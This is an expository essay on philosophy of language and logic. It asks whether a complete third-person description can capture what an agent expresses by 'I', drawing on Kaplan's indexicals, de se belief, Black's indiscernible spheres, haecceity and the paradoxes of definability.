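# Can a self-referring agent be fully described in the third person, and what does "I" add?

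## What does it mean to describe an agent completely, and what kind of word is "I"?

Anyone can describe a person from the outside, by her height, her history or the state of her brain, and the description means the same thing whoever gives it. The person herself can also say "I". For more than a century, philosophers of language and mind have disagreed about whether an outside description, however detailed, could capture everything she expresses when she says "I" and, if not, what kind of thing it would miss. Logicians study the related question of how far a system can describe itself.

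Edith Marlow, an invented example, inspects bridges in Newcastle, and somebody has compiled a file on her. It records that she is 168 centimetres tall, grew up in Hexham as the middle child of three, and has a scar on her left thumb from a sardine tin. It lists every address she has had and every meal she has eaten, and it maps each neuron in her head as it was at noon on 3 June 2025. The compilers wrote out the date because "last Tuesday" would mean a different day to anyone reading a week later. They avoided "here", "this" and especially "I" for similar reasons. A clerk who typed "I am Edith Marlow" would have made a false statement about himself. If Edith now reads the whole file, what could it leave out?

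A third-person description contains no "I", "here", "now" or "this", so anyone could state it and mean the same thing. Many of its parts are definite descriptions, phrases of the form "the so-and-so". A definite description singles something out when it is true of exactly one thing, so "the bridge inspector with the sardine scar" singles someone out only if there is exactly one such inspector.

Perry (1997), in *Indexicals and Demonstratives*, contrasts names with descriptions using the example of his son Jim, who managed a Kinko's copy shop in Lincoln, Nebraska. "Jim was born in Lincoln" is about Jim himself, and it would still be true if he had never worked at the shop. "The manager of Kinko's was born in the capital of Nebraska" is about whoever has the job and whichever city is the capital. If Omaha had been the capital and the manager had been born there, that sentence would have been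 true wherever Jim was born.

Even the sentence about the manager refers to two particular things, Kinko's and Nebraska. Perry calls a proposition (what a speaker asserts with a sentence, which is true or false) purely qualitative if unpacking all its conditions yields only further conditions, never an object. If it yields an object, he calls the proposition "lumpy". Similarly, a qualitative property is one that a speaker can state without naming any particular individual. Being 168 centimetres tall seems to be one, though that depends on whether defining a centimetre requires mentioning a particular thing. Growing up in Hexham is not, because it names a particular town. Edith's file is therefore third-person but lumpy. This matters because a file that may use names can easily single her out as "the person who is Edith Marlow", a description that already includes Edith.

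### The rule for "I"

"I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it, when and where. Other indexicals include "you", "now", "today" and "that". Indexicals differ from ambiguous words such as "bank". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* explains that an ambiguous word has a small fixed stock of meanings, whereas "you" seems to have a single meaning that lets speakers use it to refer to any number of people.

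Most current work starts from the philosopher David Kaplan's theory in *Demonstratives* (1977), which divides an expression's meaning into character and content. The character is the fixed rule for using the expression, which every competent speaker knows. The content is what the expression contributes to what the speaker says on a given occasion. The character of "I" is the rule that it refers to the speaker or writer. When Edith uses "I", its content is Edith herself, not a description of her.

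Suppose Mary and John each say "I am a philosopher", and only Mary is one. They have used the same sentence with the same character, but Mary has said something true and John something false. The theory gets there in two steps. Write *c* for a context, the setting in which someone speaks or thinks, and agent(*c*) for the person doing so. The character of "I" is a function that takes each *c* to agent(*c*), so the character of the whole sentence takes *c* to a pair:

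⟨agent(*c*), being a philosopher⟩

With Mary as agent, the pair is ⟨Mary, being a philosopher⟩. We need this pair before we can ask about truth, whether in the actual world or in another possible one. The pair is true in the actual world but false in a world where Mary went into mathematics instead.

Unlike "I", a definite description such as "the person who invented bifocals" has the same content no matter who says it. That content picks out different people in different possible worlds, since someone else might have invented bifocals. The content of "I" changes with the speaker, but once the speaker is fixed, it picks out that same person in every possible world.

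The condition of being the speaker determines whom "I" refers to, but it is not part of what the speaker says. Kaplan argues for this with the sentence "I do not exist". The sentence is false whenever anyone says it, but when Edith says it, it describes a real possibility, since her parents might never have met. If "I" contributed the condition of being the speaker, what Edith said would be true only in a situation whose speaker did not exist in that situation. No such situation is possible, so it would follow that Edith could not have failed to exist, which is absurd. Perry makes the same point by placing "I" between definite descriptions and names. Like a description, it picks out its object through a condition that the language attaches to it, and like a name, it contributes only the object to what the speaker says.

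The split also explains an oddity that bears on Edith's file. Kaplan compares "I am here now" with "David Kaplan is in Portland on 26 March 1977". If he says both in Portland on that day, they concern the same man, place and date. The second sentence could be news to somebody. The rules for the words in "I am here now" ensure that no speaker can utter it falsely, yet it is not a necessary truth, since Kaplan might have stayed at home. An amnesiac can be certain that she is here now without knowing who or where she is.

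The rule doesn't require the speaker to know anything about herself. On Kaplan's account, whoever says "I" refers to herself, even if she points at someone else, intends to refer to someone else or believes she is someone else. Philosophers have contested the rule over cases such as recorded messages. David Lewis had a more general objection, which was that Kaplan's appeals to "what is said" were unpersuasive. He thought a theory could just as well give each sentence one unvarying value that determines whether the sentence is true, given a context and a possible situation. This dispute doesn't matter for Edith, because on either theory the same sentence, with the same conventional meaning, is true when Mary says it and false when John says it, and no sentence in the file varies in that way.

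### Three kinds of belief about a person

A similar point applies to thought. Hector-Neri Castañeda, whose papers in the 1960s did much to start the modern discussion, imagined a man who has just become Editor of *Soul* but doesn't know it yet. *The Problem of De Se Attitudes* (Feit and Capone 2013) describes the case. The man reads a will in which a businessman leaves several millions to whoever is Editor of *Soul* on a certain day. He now believes that the Editor of *Soul* is a millionaire. His belief is about whoever fits that description, and he happens to fit it.

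In a companion case, the Editor looks at a photograph on a table, fails to recognise himself, and comes to believe that the man in the picture is a millionaire. This is a *de re* belief, meaning that it is about a particular individual rather than whoever fits a certain description. He would still not say "I am a millionaire". When he finally does say it, and means it, he has a first-person, or *de se*, thought, which is a belief about himself as himself. The best-known example of someone who arrives at such a thought late is John Perry's shopper, who follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket before realising that the torn sack is in his own cart.

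The Editor could also have the first-person belief without the descriptive one. He might know that he himself is rich while believing that the Editor of *Soul* is a poor man called Richard Penniless.

Ordinary English blurs these differences. Suppose Barack Obama, with temporary amnesia, sees a tall man in a group photograph whose caption reads "Barack Obama". Feit and Capone point out that "Obama believes that he is tall" is then true on one reading and false on another. "Obama believes that he himself is tall" is false on any reading.

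Logical notation can blur them too. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, distinguished believing that there are spies from believing of a particular person that he is a spy. In his example, Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and believes he is a spy. Ralph is also sure that a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing once at the beach, is not a spy. Both men are Bernard J. Ortcutt. Quine treats belief about a particular person as a relation among a believer, a person and an attribute. On this account, Ralph attributes being a spy to Ortcutt and also attributes not being a spy to him. Quine does not count this as a contradiction, because Ralph never combines the two beliefs into a belief, about anyone, that he both is and is not a spy.

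This works well for Ralph. But Quine then applies the same pattern to "Someone believes he is Napoleon", which becomes "there is someone, *w*, who believes being Napoleon of *w*". This is too weak, because it is true of a man who sees his reflection in a shop window, takes it for a stranger, and believes that stranger is Napoleon, even though he doesn't believe that he himself is Napoleon. Quine was working on a different problem, when a quantifier outside a belief report can bind a variable inside it, but his formula shows how easily a belief about oneself as oneself can be mistaken for a belief about someone who happens to be oneself.

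Another puzzle often comes up in arguments about "I". The evening star, Hesperus, and the morning star, Phosphorus, are both the planet Venus. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hammurabi took them for two heavenly bodies and believed that Hesperus rose in the evening and that Phosphorus did not. He was rational but lacked information about the sky. Yet if a belief were only a link between a believer, an object and a property, he would have been irrational, because he would have accepted and rejected the same thing about the same object. Gottlob Frege, in *On Sense and Reference* (1892), answered by distinguishing a name's reference, in this case the planet, from its sense, which contains the way the name presents the planet. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have the same reference but different senses, so a person can believe something of Venus when thinking of it in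 one of these ways but not in the other.

When Edith learns that she is Edith Marlow, perhaps she is like Hammurabi hearing about Venus: she has found a second way of thinking about a thing already on her list, and the list gets no longer. Anyone who holds that "I" adds no fact will want to say something like this. But "Hesperus" can be given a description that anyone can use, "the bright body in the evening sky", and it is much harder to find one for "I". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* illustrates the difficulty with Bob Smith, who says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics." On Frege's theory, Smith's "I" should indicate how Alice thinks of him, but she does not think of him as "I".

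Kaplan instead uses character to explain what Frege explained with sense. He imagines seeing, reflected in a window, a man whose pants appear to be on fire. If the man is Kaplan, "His pants are on fire" and "My pants are on fire" have the same content. But they differ in character, and he will behave very differently depending on which he thinks. So character is the way in which a person believes a content.

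Critics object that contents are then a poor record of what people believe. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* (2001), Fred looks directly at Barney's left side, which is in a business suit, and sees Barney's right side in a mirror, in what look like swimming trunks. Not realizing that both are Barney, Fred says, "You are wearing a business suit, but he is not." The content of this sentence is a contradiction, yet Fred is rational. Kaplan can reply that "you" and "he" have different characters, but then much of what matters about Fred's state of mind is how he believes something, not what he believes.

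### Three questions about one file

Someone who asks whether Edith's file is complete may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether the description is true of her and nothing else. The second is whether Edith would know who she is from reading and accepting all of it, which is a question about her state of mind. The third is whether the file omits some fact about her, which doesn't depend on anyone reading it. Writers often conflate these questions, usually by concluding from Edith's ignorance that the file omits a fact.

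Singling out takes very little. If each birth certificate has its own number, then "the person whose birth certificate has number 4471902" is true of one woman, and it omits nearly everything about her. Nor need it help her to know who she is. Say she has had a blow to the head and reads the file in hospital. It fits her and no one else, and she believes every line, but she may take it to be about some other bridge inspector. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) mentions a common comparison: she has an accurate map and does not know where on it to put the arrow marked "you are here". (The arrow need not mark a place or a time. What she cannot find is herself among the people.)

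If a nurse held up Edith's photograph and said "That's you", Edith would learn who she is while learning almost nothing new about Edith Marlow. The nurse would also have used "you", which the compilers of the file could not. So a person can learn who she is without anything like a complete description. She can refer to herself and her surroundings knowing even less. In Kaplan's example, a kidnapped heiress is locked in the trunk of a car, with no idea of the time or where she is. When she thinks "It is quiet here now", she still refers to that place and that moment.

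Edith's ignorance in the hospital does not by itself prove that the file omits a fact. Hammurabi's ignorance about Phosphorus did not mean that a full account of Venus would leave out one of its properties. Anyone who thinks Edith learns a further fact when she learns who she is needs an argument that her case is unlike his. If she learns no such fact, we still need an explanation of what changed.

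The description may also fit more than one person, even though each of them can still use "I" to refer to themselves alone. Kaplan imagines identical twins, Castor and Pollux, raised under matching conditions, with a machine that corrects their brains if they start to differ. Each sincerely says "My brother was born before I was", but only Castor is right. A qualitative description of Castor's inner life, however detailed, is also true of Pollux, but when Castor says "I" he refers to Castor. Adding who was born first to a file would still distinguish the twins. That remedy would fail if their surroundings matched as well as their brains, as in a universe with two identical halves and an Edith in each. A purely qualitative file on one Edith, whatever its length, would be equally true of the other.

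## Can a finite list of properties single out one agent?

A birth certificate number singles Edith out at a stroke. Suppose instead that her compilers may record only yes-or-no properties, and that the candidates are the 8 billion or so people now alive. If half of all people were born before July, recording that Edith was leaves 4 billion candidates, and another property that splits those evenly leaves 2 billion. No yes-or-no property can guarantee more than this, because whenever one answer leaves fewer than half the candidates, the other leaves more. After *k* even splits, 8,000,000,000 / 2ᵏ people remain. That number falls below one once *k* is greater than

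log₂ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 32.9

so 33 properties could separate everybody on Earth.

The calculation assumes that the properties split people evenly and are independent, so that half of those who share Edith's first ten answers also share her eleventh. But real properties overlap. Once the compilers have recorded that she inspects bridges, adding that she has worn a hard hat rules out hardly anyone. Even if the answers were as independent as coin tosses, 33 of them would leave about a 60 per cent chance that somebody else matched her by luck, though ten more would bring it below one in a thousand. A rare property rules out far more than half of the candidates for someone who has it. If one person in a million has a sardine-tin scar on the left thumb, that entry alone cuts 8 billion people to 8,000.

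Even with badly chosen properties, a finite list can single out Edith as long as everyone else differs from her in some way. The compilers could go through the other 7,999,999,999 people and, for each, write down one thing that is true of her and false of that person. With finitely many candidates, then, every list fails only if someone else matches Edith in every respect the compilers may mention.

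### Two iron spheres

In *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, Black (1952) challenged the principle, made famous by Leibniz, that no two things can share all their properties. If the principle is true, nobody could match Edith exactly. Black imagined a universe containing only two spheres of chemically pure iron, each a mile across, with the same temperature, colour and so on.

Black wrote the paper as a dialogue between a defender of the principle and a critic. The defender starts with a quick proof that any two things, *a* and *b*, differ in at least one property, since only *a* has the property of being identical with *a*. The critic replies that "*a* has the property of being identical with *a*" is a long way of saying that *a* is *a*, and that the proof shows only that different things are different. Gonzalo Rodriguez-Pereyra agrees in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The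 Identity of Indiscernibles*, that this version is trivial. The version worth arguing about covers only qualitative properties, including relational ones such as being next to a tower.

Could relations tell the spheres apart? Each is some distance from the other, the defender says, and no distance from itself. True, says the critic, but that goes for both. Each has the property of being two miles from a sphere one mile across, and each is in the same place as itself. The defender then tries places: surely the spheres occupy different ones. But in this universe the only reason for calling the places different is that different spheres occupy them, so the places can't be what distinguishes the spheres. (If places existed in their own right, a description would still have to tell one from the other, and in a symmetrical space they match as well.)

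The defender also asks the critic simply to consider one of the spheres, and the critic asks which one. He says that to name a spider in his garden, you must first catch one or describe it uniquely, and nobody can do either with the spheres. He allows that a traveller could arrive and call one of them "Castor", but one sphere would then be on the traveller's left and the other on his right, so the universe would no longer be the symmetrical one the critic described.

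The defender's more serious complaint is that nobody could ever detect the second sphere if it differed in no way from the first. If undetectable duplicates were possible, the defender says, the critic might have twenty hands. The critic replies that we can count things without telling them apart. For example, two magnetic poles very close together produce a field that shows there are two, even if nobody can examine either separately. Some later philosophers have tried to use this to defend Leibniz. They call the spheres "weakly discernible" because each is two miles from the other but not from itself. Rodriguez-Pereyra accepts the observation but denies that it helps, since the spheres still share all their qualitative properties. A qualitative description can therefore include "there are exactly two spheres", but no part of it would be true of just one of them.

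Ian Hacking argued that Black's two spheres could equally well be described as one sphere in a space so tightly curved that anyone who travels two diameters in a straight line from the sphere arrives back at it. Adams (1979) replied in *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity* that a universe with two globes and a universe with one seem to be different possibilities, whatever the geometry. It is hard to see how to persuade someone who doesn't share that intuition. But a defender of the principle needs to show that Black's original story is contradictory, and Hacking's redescription doesn't show this.

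Even if Leibniz is right that no two individuals share all their properties, a finite list might not be enough to single one out. On his view, as Adams explains it, the concept that fixes an individual is infinitely complex, and only God can grasp it. Suppose there were infinitely many near-copies of Edith, the first matching her in the first entry of her file, the second in the first two entries, and so on without end. Each copy would differ from her somewhere, but any finite list of entries the compilers chose would also fit some copy.

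### Rearranging things without changing anything

Logicians have a general test that explains why a list of properties fails to single out one of the two spheres. A structure is a collection of things with certain properties and relations. A formula is a condition on *x* that uses words for those properties and relations, along with "not", "and", "there is" and "is the same thing as", but no names. A thing is definable if some formula is true of it alone. (Definability is always relative to a particular language, since an unrestricted notion leads to paradox.) An automorphism is a rearrangement of the things that leaves all the properties and relations unchanged. Swapping the two spheres is an automorphism.

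If *h* is an automorphism that moves *a* to *h*(*a*), then for every formula φ,

φ is true of *a* if and only if φ is true of *h*(*a*).

For the simplest formulas, such as "*x* is iron", *a* satisfies the formula exactly when *h*(*a*) does, by the definition of an automorphism. This match still holds when formulas are extended with "not", "and" or "there is". For example, if *a* satisfies "there is something two miles from *x*" because of some object *b*, then *h*(*a*) satisfies it because of *h*(*b*). Longer formulas are built from shorter ones in these ways, so the match holds at any length. So if some automorphism moves a thing, no formula defines that thing, and making the file longer doesn't help.

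Leitgeb and Ladyman describe Black's spheres as the standard philosophical example of such a structure, and they give the complex numbers as a mathematical example. Swapping every complex number with its conjugate leaves the structure unchanged, but it exchanges *i* and −*i*. Any formula in the language of arithmetic that is true of one is therefore true of the other, including "its square is −1".

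In a finite structure the converse also holds: if no automorphism moves a thing, some formula defines it. With finitely many things and relations, we can write one long formula that specifies how many things there are, how they are all related, and which position *x* occupies. If the formula were true of two things, matching up the positions would give an automorphism that carries one to the other. The converse can fail in infinite structures. No automorphism of the real numbers, with addition and multiplication, moves any number, but there are more real numbers than formulas, so some real numbers have no formula that defines them.

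Three agents are enough to see the test at work. Call them A, B and C, where the letters are for our convenience and are not part of the language. Its only relation is admiring. Suppose first that A admires B, B admires C, and nobody admires anyone else. Each of them is then definable:

- A: nobody admires *x*.
- B: somebody admires *x*, and *x* admires somebody.
- C: *x* admires nobody.

If C also admires A, the three agents form a circle. If we then move A to B's position, B to C's and C to A's, everyone still admires the next person round. This rotation moves all three agents, so none of them is definable, and every formula with one blank is true of all of them or of none. For example, all three satisfy "*x* admires somebody who admires somebody who admires *x*".

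If we add the name "Alpha" to the language and attach it to A, the rotation is no longer an automorphism, because it would move Alpha. B is now "the one whom Alpha admires" and C is "the one who admires Alpha". A single name makes all three agents definable, and it would do the same for the spheres, since the second is "the one that isn't Castor". But if each agent admired both of the others, naming A would leave B and C interchangeable.

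### Is "I" like the added name?

When A says "I", she can define the other two as "the one I admire" and "the one who admires me", so for her "I" works as well as "Alpha" did. But when B says "the one I admire", she means C, whereas "Alpha" stands for A whoever uses it. If all three wrote down everything they could about who admires whom, using "I" but no names, their pages would be identical: "I admire someone who admires someone who admires me." A reader could not match any of the unsigned pages to its writer.

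We gave "Alpha" its reference from outside the circle, which broke the symmetry. Names introduced by people inside a symmetrical universe work differently. Adams imagines a society on each of Black's spheres, matching in every detail, including language. If the people on Castor call their own sphere "Castor", their twins on Pollux use the same word for Pollux. Such names therefore behave much as "I" does, with one rule of use and a different reference on each side. A speaker of "I" needs no outsider to fix its reference, and she doesn't have to pick herself out first, as the critic had to catch his spider.

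It matters that all three agents speak. If only A said "I", a third-person description could single her out as "the one who is speaking". Her speaking would then make her definable, and any other sound from her would have done as well.

### Adams and the dragon with ten horns

When A says "I" in the circle, she refers to one agent whom no qualitative formula defines. One possible conclusion is that being A involves something more than having her qualities. This is traditionally called a haecceity, or "thisness", an idea that goes back to the medieval philosopher John Duns Scotus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Haecceity* (2003), he thought of a haecceity as a non-qualitative property, not as a bare object underneath the qualities.

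Adams defines a thisness as the property of being identical with a certain individual. Even Leibniz could agree that everybody has one in this sense, but he would add that each person's thisness is a qualitative property, an immensely long combination of qualities that amounts to being that person. Adams warns that the way we use names and "I" can't settle whether Leibniz is right. We may well refer to people without knowing any qualities that only they could have, but Leibniz thought so too, since he believed that we can't know the full combination.

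What would settle it, Adams argues, is a possible case in which two individuals share every qualitative property. If both of them had all the same qualities, then being one of them in particular could not consist in having those qualities. Black's spheres are one candidate. For readers who are unsure about the spheres, Adams offers an argument that begins with a case hardly anyone would reject:

1. There could have been two men who were qualitatively alike, surroundings included, except for one night when they were both 27. The dragon in one man's nightmare had ten horns, and the dragon in the other's had seven. Any further differences that this caused were slight.
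2. They are two men, because one of them has a property that the other lacks.
3. The man who dreamed of ten horns could have dreamed of seven, with nothing else altered apart from details bound up with the dream. He and his twin would both still have existed.
4. If two people are distinct, they could not have been one and the same person.
5. With seven horns in each dream, no qualitative difference between the men remains. They don't even differ in what might have happened to them, since either could have been the one who dreamed of ten.

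So there could have been two people with all the same qualitative properties, and the thisness of each would not be a quality. Adams thinks it would be odd if being a particular individual were non-qualitative only in symmetrical universes, so he concludes that no thisness is qualitative. That includes Edith's, even if 33 properties happen to be true of her alone.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that both men would still have existed without the three horns. Similar reasoning fails for some other things, such as sets. The sets {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} differ in only one member, but anyone who lists both without the 3 lists the same set twice. Why couldn't people be like that? In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Rodriguez-Pereyra argues that either Adams has no adequate support for the step from nearly alike to exactly alike, or whatever supports it shows directly that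 exact duplicates are possible, which makes the nearly identical twins unnecessary.

Adams does offer some support by considering the men at 22, before they have had the dreams, when nothing has happened to distinguish them. They are already two people, and it seems wrong that this should depend on a nightmare five years away. If it doesn't, they would have been two people even if the nightmares had matched. Sets have no such history, so the comparison with them is much weaker. An opponent can reply that the men did differ at 22, since one of them was going to dream of ten horns. That is true if facts about the future already hold, but it would be strange if their being two people depended on such a fact.

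### Could everything still be qualitative?

The opposing view is qualitativism. In the version that Murphy (2025) examines most closely in *Haecceitism and Symmetry-Breaking*, there are facts about particular individuals, but qualitative facts underlie and determine all of them. Part of the view's appeal is its economy, since Shamik Dasgupta argues, as Builes summarises in *Eight Arguments for First-Person Realism*, that non-qualitative facts are redundant and undetectable. If Castor and Pollux had exchanged roles throughout history, every measurement would have come out the same.

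A qualitativist can try to admit Black's spheres, and Murphy thinks that Adams was wrong to treat them as an immediate refutation. "There are two spheres exactly alike" is itself a qualitative fact, and perhaps it is the fact that underlies the existence of both. The trouble starts when the spheres have different futures. Let Castor and Pollux be exactly alike for one second. In one possible history Castor then lasts for a second longer than Pollux, and in another Pollux lasts longer than Castor. A qualitative account of either history is the same: two matching spheres, one of which outlived the other. But there seem to be two possibilities here, and if there are, the qualities do not fix everything. (Adams also tells a story of this kind from the standpoint of someone living on one of the globes, which brings in the separate question of first-person facts.)

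Murphy considers the possible replies and objects to each. Some qualitativists say that there is no real fact about which sphere outlives the other. Murphy objects that if there really is a sphere over there, it must be a particular sphere, so this reply requires denying that material objects really exist. Another reply is that only one of the two histories is possible, so that Castor, say, can outlive Pollux but not the other way round. In that case, if Castor ceased to exist, Pollux would have to as well, with nothing passing between them to explain it.

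Murphy prefers a third reply, though he thinks it has significant drawbacks. On this reply, if either sphere had lasted longer, both would have been different spheres from the beginning, and neither would have been Castor or Pollux. This is less arbitrary than it sounds, because Dasgupta has argued that qualitativists should take the basic fact about a group of related things to be a single fact about the whole pattern. If any part of the pattern were different, the basic fact would be different too, and it may then involve different individuals. However, the reply is available only on some theories of time, such as the view that facts about the whole of history hold timelessly.

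The same reply would block Adams's argument about the dreamers by rejecting its third premise. It would imply that if the dragon had had three fewer horns, neither man would have existed, and two others would have lived nearly the same lives. It is hard to accept that a man's existence depends on a detail of a dream he has forgotten. Adams's view handles cases like this one better, while qualitativism gives a simpler picture of the world, and there is no agreed way to weigh these advantages against each other. Much of the disagreement doesn't matter for Edith's file, since a qualitativist who admits exact duplicates faces the same limit on lists as a haecceitist.

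### Would a haecceity complete the file?

Suppose the compilers stop relying on qualities and add a last line: "She has the property of being identical with Edith Marlow." The line still belongs in a third-person description, and it completes the file in the sense that it is true of exactly one woman, even in a universe with two matching halves.

Edith's thisness is the property of being identical with Edith, not the property of being called "Edith". Adams (1981) draws the same distinction for Jimmy Carter in *Actualism and Thisness*. Edith could change her name and keep her thisness, and someone else could take the name without acquiring her thisness.

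The line adds no more to the description than a name would, though. In the circle of three, a special property that only A has breaks the symmetry just as the name "Alpha" does, and B can then be described as "the one whom the possessor of that property admires". The compilers must also be able to refer to Edith before they can write the line. The doubled universe contains two Ediths and two teams of compilers. Each team writes "identical with Edith Marlow" about the woman in its own half, so the two files still match letter for letter. If a haecceity exists, it affects which woman each file is about, but a reader who doesn't already know which one that is can't find out from the last line.

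The line wouldn't help Edith in her hospital bed either. Adams notes that a person might know many facts involving Gerald Ford's thisness without realising that the man disappearing over the hill in a golf cart is Ford.

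## Do the paradoxes of definability show that "I" cannot be defined?

The language for the circle of three agents had only one word, for admiring, so it was easy to see which agents it could define, but this is harder to see for English. If "definable" means definable in any words at all, it leads to contradictions, several of which mathematicians found in the first years of the twentieth century. In *On defining 'I'*, Didehvar (2009) argued that nobody can define "I". His argument seems related to those paradoxes, so we first consider what they establish.

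The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) credits one of the simplest to G. G. Berry, an Oxford librarian. Some English phrases pick out whole numbers, as "the sum of five and seven" picks out 12. With 26 letters and a space, there are fewer than 10¹⁴² strings shorter than a hundred characters, and most of them are gibberish. The whole numbers never run out, so some of them have no description that short, and one of these must be the smallest. It is

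the least whole number that no description of fewer than a hundred characters picks out.

But that phrase has only 87 characters, counting the spaces, and it seems to pick the number out.

The contradiction disappears if we replace English with a formal language of arithmetic, which has symbols for numbers, addition, multiplication and logic. Only finitely many of its formulas have fewer than a thousand symbols. We could therefore write a single formula for "*x* is not the only number that satisfies the first of these, nor the only one that satisfies the second", and so on to the last. If we add that *x* is the least such number, we have defined Berry's number for that language. The formula is far longer than a thousand symbols, so there is no contradiction. In English, by contrast, the words "picks out" seem to cover every phrase, including the one in which they occur.

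### Richard's number

Jules Richard, who taught at a lycée in Dijon, published a more elaborate paradox at about the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradoxes and Contemporary Logic* gives his construction for French, but it works as well in English:

1. List all finite strings of letters, with the shorter ones first and strings of the same length in alphabetical order.
2. Cross out every string that does not define a real number (a number with a decimal expansion, which may be endless). The strings that remain define *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ and so on.
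3. Let *N* be the number between 0 and 1 whose *n*th decimal digit is one more than the *n*th digit of *uₙ*, or 1 if that digit is 8 or 9.

Suppose that the list began with these four phrases:

| Phrase | Number | Digit to change | Digit of *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| a half | 0.**5**000… | 5 | 6 |
| one third | 0.3**3**33… | 3 | 4 |
| e minus two | 0.71**8**2… | 8 | 1 |
| pi minus three | 0.141**5**… | 5 | 6 |

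*N* would then begin 0.6416. It differs from *u*₁ in the first digit, from *u*₂ in the second, and in general from *u*ₙ in the *n*th. (The rule never produces a 0 or a 9, so *N* cannot be a number on the list written another way, as 0.4999… is another way of writing 0.5000….) So *N* is not on the list. But the three instructions are a finite string that defines *N*, so *N* must be on the list.

Richard thought his definition of *N* was circular because it refers to the collection of all definable numbers, which would include *N* itself. Henri Poincaré and Bertrand Russell took up this idea. As a general objection it seems too strict, since "the tallest person in the village" also refers to a collection that includes the person it picks out, and it does no harm. Richard's definition is more tightly circular. If his instructions come *k*th among the strings that remain, the *k*th digit of *N*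 has to differ from the *k*th digit of the number those instructions define, which is *N*. Nobody can carry out the instructions at that digit, so nobody can decide at step 2 whether to cross them out.

### Tarski's theorem

In the 1930s Alfred Tarski turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem. Each formula in the formal language of arithmetic can be given a code number. We can then picture a table with a row for each formula that has one blank and a column for each number. An entry is "yes" if the formula is true of the number. The diagonal entries show whether each formula is true of its own code.

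Reversing every entry on the diagonal gives a sequence that corresponds to the condition "*x* is the code of a formula that is not true of *x*". This sequence differs from each row at the diagonal, so no formula of the language expresses the condition. But the language has a word for "not", so if it could also express "the formula with code *b* is true of *a*", it could express the condition. It therefore cannot express that relation. *Hilbert's tenth problem, Gödel's incompleteness, Halting problem, a unifying perspective* (2018) states Tarski's theorem in this form.

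The diagonal construction can also produce a single sentence that refers to its own code. Let *d*(*n*) be the code of the sentence we get by writing the number *n* in the blank of formula *n*. This is a mechanical operation on numbers, and arithmetic can express it. Pick any property *F* of numbers that the language can express, and proceed as follows:

- Write the formula "*d*(*x*) has property *F*", and let *g* be its code.
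- Put *g* in the blank. The resulting sentence, *S*, is true exactly when *d*(*g*) has property *F*.
- By the definition of *d*, the number *d*(*g*) is the code of *S*.

So *S* is true exactly when its own code has property *F*. If *F* could be the property of not being the code of a true sentence, *S* would be true exactly when it was not true. The language therefore has no formula true of all and only the codes of its true sentences. This is the better-known form of the theorem, and its proof is a careful version of the liar paradox, "This sentence is not true." But *S* contains no "I" or "this". It refers to itself by an arithmetical description that anyone could use, so at least one kind of self-reference needs no indexical.

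Hamkins (2022), in *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory has a pointwise-definable end extension*, extends the result from truth to definability. The arithmetic version of the argument takes any sentence σ and forms the condition "σ, and *x* = 0", which defines 0 if σ is true and nothing if σ is false. A language that could express "this formula defines that number" could therefore also express "σ is true", by saying that this condition defines 0. Since the language of arithmetic can't express truth for its own sentences, it can't express "defines" for its own formulas either.

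A richer language can express what each formula of the first language defines, but it cannot do the same for its own formulas. Richard's *N* is then an ordinary number that the richer language can define and the first cannot. It is less clear whether this resolves the paradox in English, since English appears to contain its own word "definable", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution. But the compilers of Edith's file can avoid the problem, because they need words for scars, bridges and birth certificates but don't need "definable" or "true".

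### Are there too few definitions to go round?

Some mathematicians use the diagonal to reach a more general conclusion, that there are real numbers nobody could ever define. They argue that we can list all definitions, since they are finite strings, but Georg Cantor proved that no list contains every real number. Hamkins, Linetsky and Reitz (2011), in *Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory*, call this the math-tea argument, because one might hear it at a mathematics tea. Tsirelson (2019), in *Can each number be specified by a finite text?*, admits that he used to repeat it.

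Hamkins's eight-year-old son answered that if his father told him any number, he would describe it. His father would have had to describe the number first, but the boy had noticed that nobody can give an example of a number that can't be described. Julius König had found a similar difficulty in 1905. If the real numbers have an order in which every collection has a first member, then "the first real number that no words define" seems to define that very number.

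The argument is sound for any fixed structure and a language whose formulas we can list. In the real numbers with their order, addition and multiplication, the definable numbers are exactly the algebraic ones, which solve polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. So √2 is definable but π is not. If we add the sine function to the language, π becomes definable as the smallest positive number whose sine is 0. But adding any finite number of words still leaves some numbers without a definition.

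People who make this argument, however, usually mean any definition that mathematics allows, including any formula about the whole universe of sets. To count the numbers definable in this sense, we would have to pair each one with a formula that defines it. Tarski's theorem implies that set theory cannot in general express which formula defines which object. Without the pairing, the argument has no list of definable numbers to use.

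Hamkins and colleagues describe universes in which the conclusion is false. They call a model of set theory, meaning a structure in which the axioms hold, "pointwise definable" if each object in it has a formula that defines it. John Myhill saw in 1952 that such models exist, provided that the axioms are consistent. One can build them by starting with a model in which a formula orders all the objects so that whenever anything meets a condition, some object is the first to meet it, and then discarding every object that no formula defines.

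Suppose something in the original model meets a condition that mentions only surviving objects. The first thing to meet that condition is definable by that description, so it survives too. Because the survivors always include such examples, the same formulas are true of them as before. So the axioms of set theory still hold, and each survivor's definition is still true of it alone.

Every real number in the smaller model is definable, and Cantor's theorem that no list includes all the real numbers is still true in the model. We can list these numbers from outside by their formulas, but that list is not in the model, and the theorem concerns only lists that are. Tarski had argued that one could use a diagonal argument on such an outside list to specify a particular set that the original language cannot define. Doyle (2011), in *Maybe there's no such thing as a random sequence*, objects that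 the new set may not belong to the original universe, in which case it is not an example of an undefinable thing there.

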